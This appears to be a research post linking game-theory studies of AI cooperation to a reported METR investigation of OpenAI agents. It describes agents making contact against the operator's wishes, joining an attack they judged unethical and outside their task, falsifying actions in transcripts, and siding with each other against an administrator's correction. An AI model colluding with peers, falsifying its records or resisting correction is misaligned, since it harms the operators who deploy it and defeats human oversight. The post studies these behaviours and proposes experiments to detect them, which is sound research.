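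One could have predicted part of this from Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt with one-word messages, which suggests that agents with a common interest and a way to talk will coordinate. But the players in that game knew about each other and were allowed to talk. The game couldn't show that agents would make contact against the operator's wishes, or whom they would harm together.

METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that no important information was removed without a note. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified actions, whereas players in a game can't edit the log because the program keeps it.

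### Why did they join?

The exchange of information is easy to explain, because the agents had the same problem and all stood to gain from sharing what they knew. The attack is harder to explain. METR found that agents recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". The agents wrote down these reasons, but other things may have caused them to act. METR didn't investigate how training produced the behaviour, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

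The agents may have joined because recruiters persuaded them to. Developers train language models to do what messages ask, and a request from another agent looks much like a request from a user. The recruiters' pressure fits this explanation. If it is right, agents that receive the same information without any requests should join much less often.

Another possibility is that the agents were imitating human texts, which are full of rebels, teams and people who take risks for a cause. Agents wrote about the "collective" and expressed excitement at finding each other. This is weak evidence, because a model that learned to write from people would use such words whatever caused its behavior. Researchers could rerun the situation with the other agents described as "parallel processes" and see whether fewer agents help.

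Training may also have rewarded cooperation directly, if agents received a shared reward for what their group achieved. According to METR, OpenAI has said that its agents had been making unsanctioned contact during training since May. Training therefore plausibly played some role, but the rewards needn't have been shared. If contact helped individual agents pass their tasks, individual rewards would have encouraged more of it. It would help to compare versions of the model from before and after May and to play one-shot games with each. Outsiders can't do either. METR had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers had no access at the time.

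These explanations can all be true. An agent could have learned what a team is from human texts, learned in training that teams pass more tests, and still have joined one only because somebody asked.

### What games leave out

Players in a game usually know what each outcome is worth, but the agents in the OpenAI test had to guess. Within hours, they had a general way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, there was no such check. Someone who analysed the true payoffs would have predicted that the agents would hand in their answers and stop. Instead, they worked together for days. An experimenter could come closer to these conditions by describing the scoring only vaguely and asking players what they believe it is.

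Most experimenters decide who plays whom. In the evenly split population from the replicator example, where players met at random, cooperators averaged 1 point and defectors 2. If the cooperators can find and choose each other, they get 2 points each and the defectors get 1, although nobody has changed strategy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between two groups, but wrote the list of groups themselves. In the OpenAI test, agents with the same task formed teams on their own, and recruiters chose the agents with the least to lose.

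When a paper says that the players couldn't communicate, it means that the program gave them no way to send messages. That rules out communication in a game with two buttons, but agents with real software tools may be able to invent their own channels. An experimenter could test for this by including a shared notepad that the prompt doesn't mention, in an environment with no outside connection, and recording how many agents find it, how many use it, and how many stop when a rule forbids it.

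The standard measures count only the players' points, so they miss harm to others, such as customers who pay more when firms cooperate on prices. With AI agents, the person harmed may be the one who deployed them. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) warns that agents could collude by accident even if each does what it is meant to do. Agents can also side with each other against a correction. When a technical failure led the Village's agents to vote out Claude Code, an administrator explained what had happened, but the agents let the vote stand, and one of them recorded the failure as a false excuse.

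This is the easiest of the four to add to a game. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the operator loses 3 points for every cooperative move. Mutual defection gives the agents 2 points in total, and the operator loses nothing. Mutual cooperation gives the agents 4 points but the operator loses 6, so the overall result falls from 2 to −2 while normalised welfare rises from 0 to 1. The experimenter could tell half of the pairs about this loss and tell the other half that the operator loses nothing. If a model cooperates 80% of the time in both halves, the operator's loss isn't affecting its choices. If another model's rate drops to 10% when the operator loses points, that model looks less cooperative by the usual measure, but its operator would prefer it.
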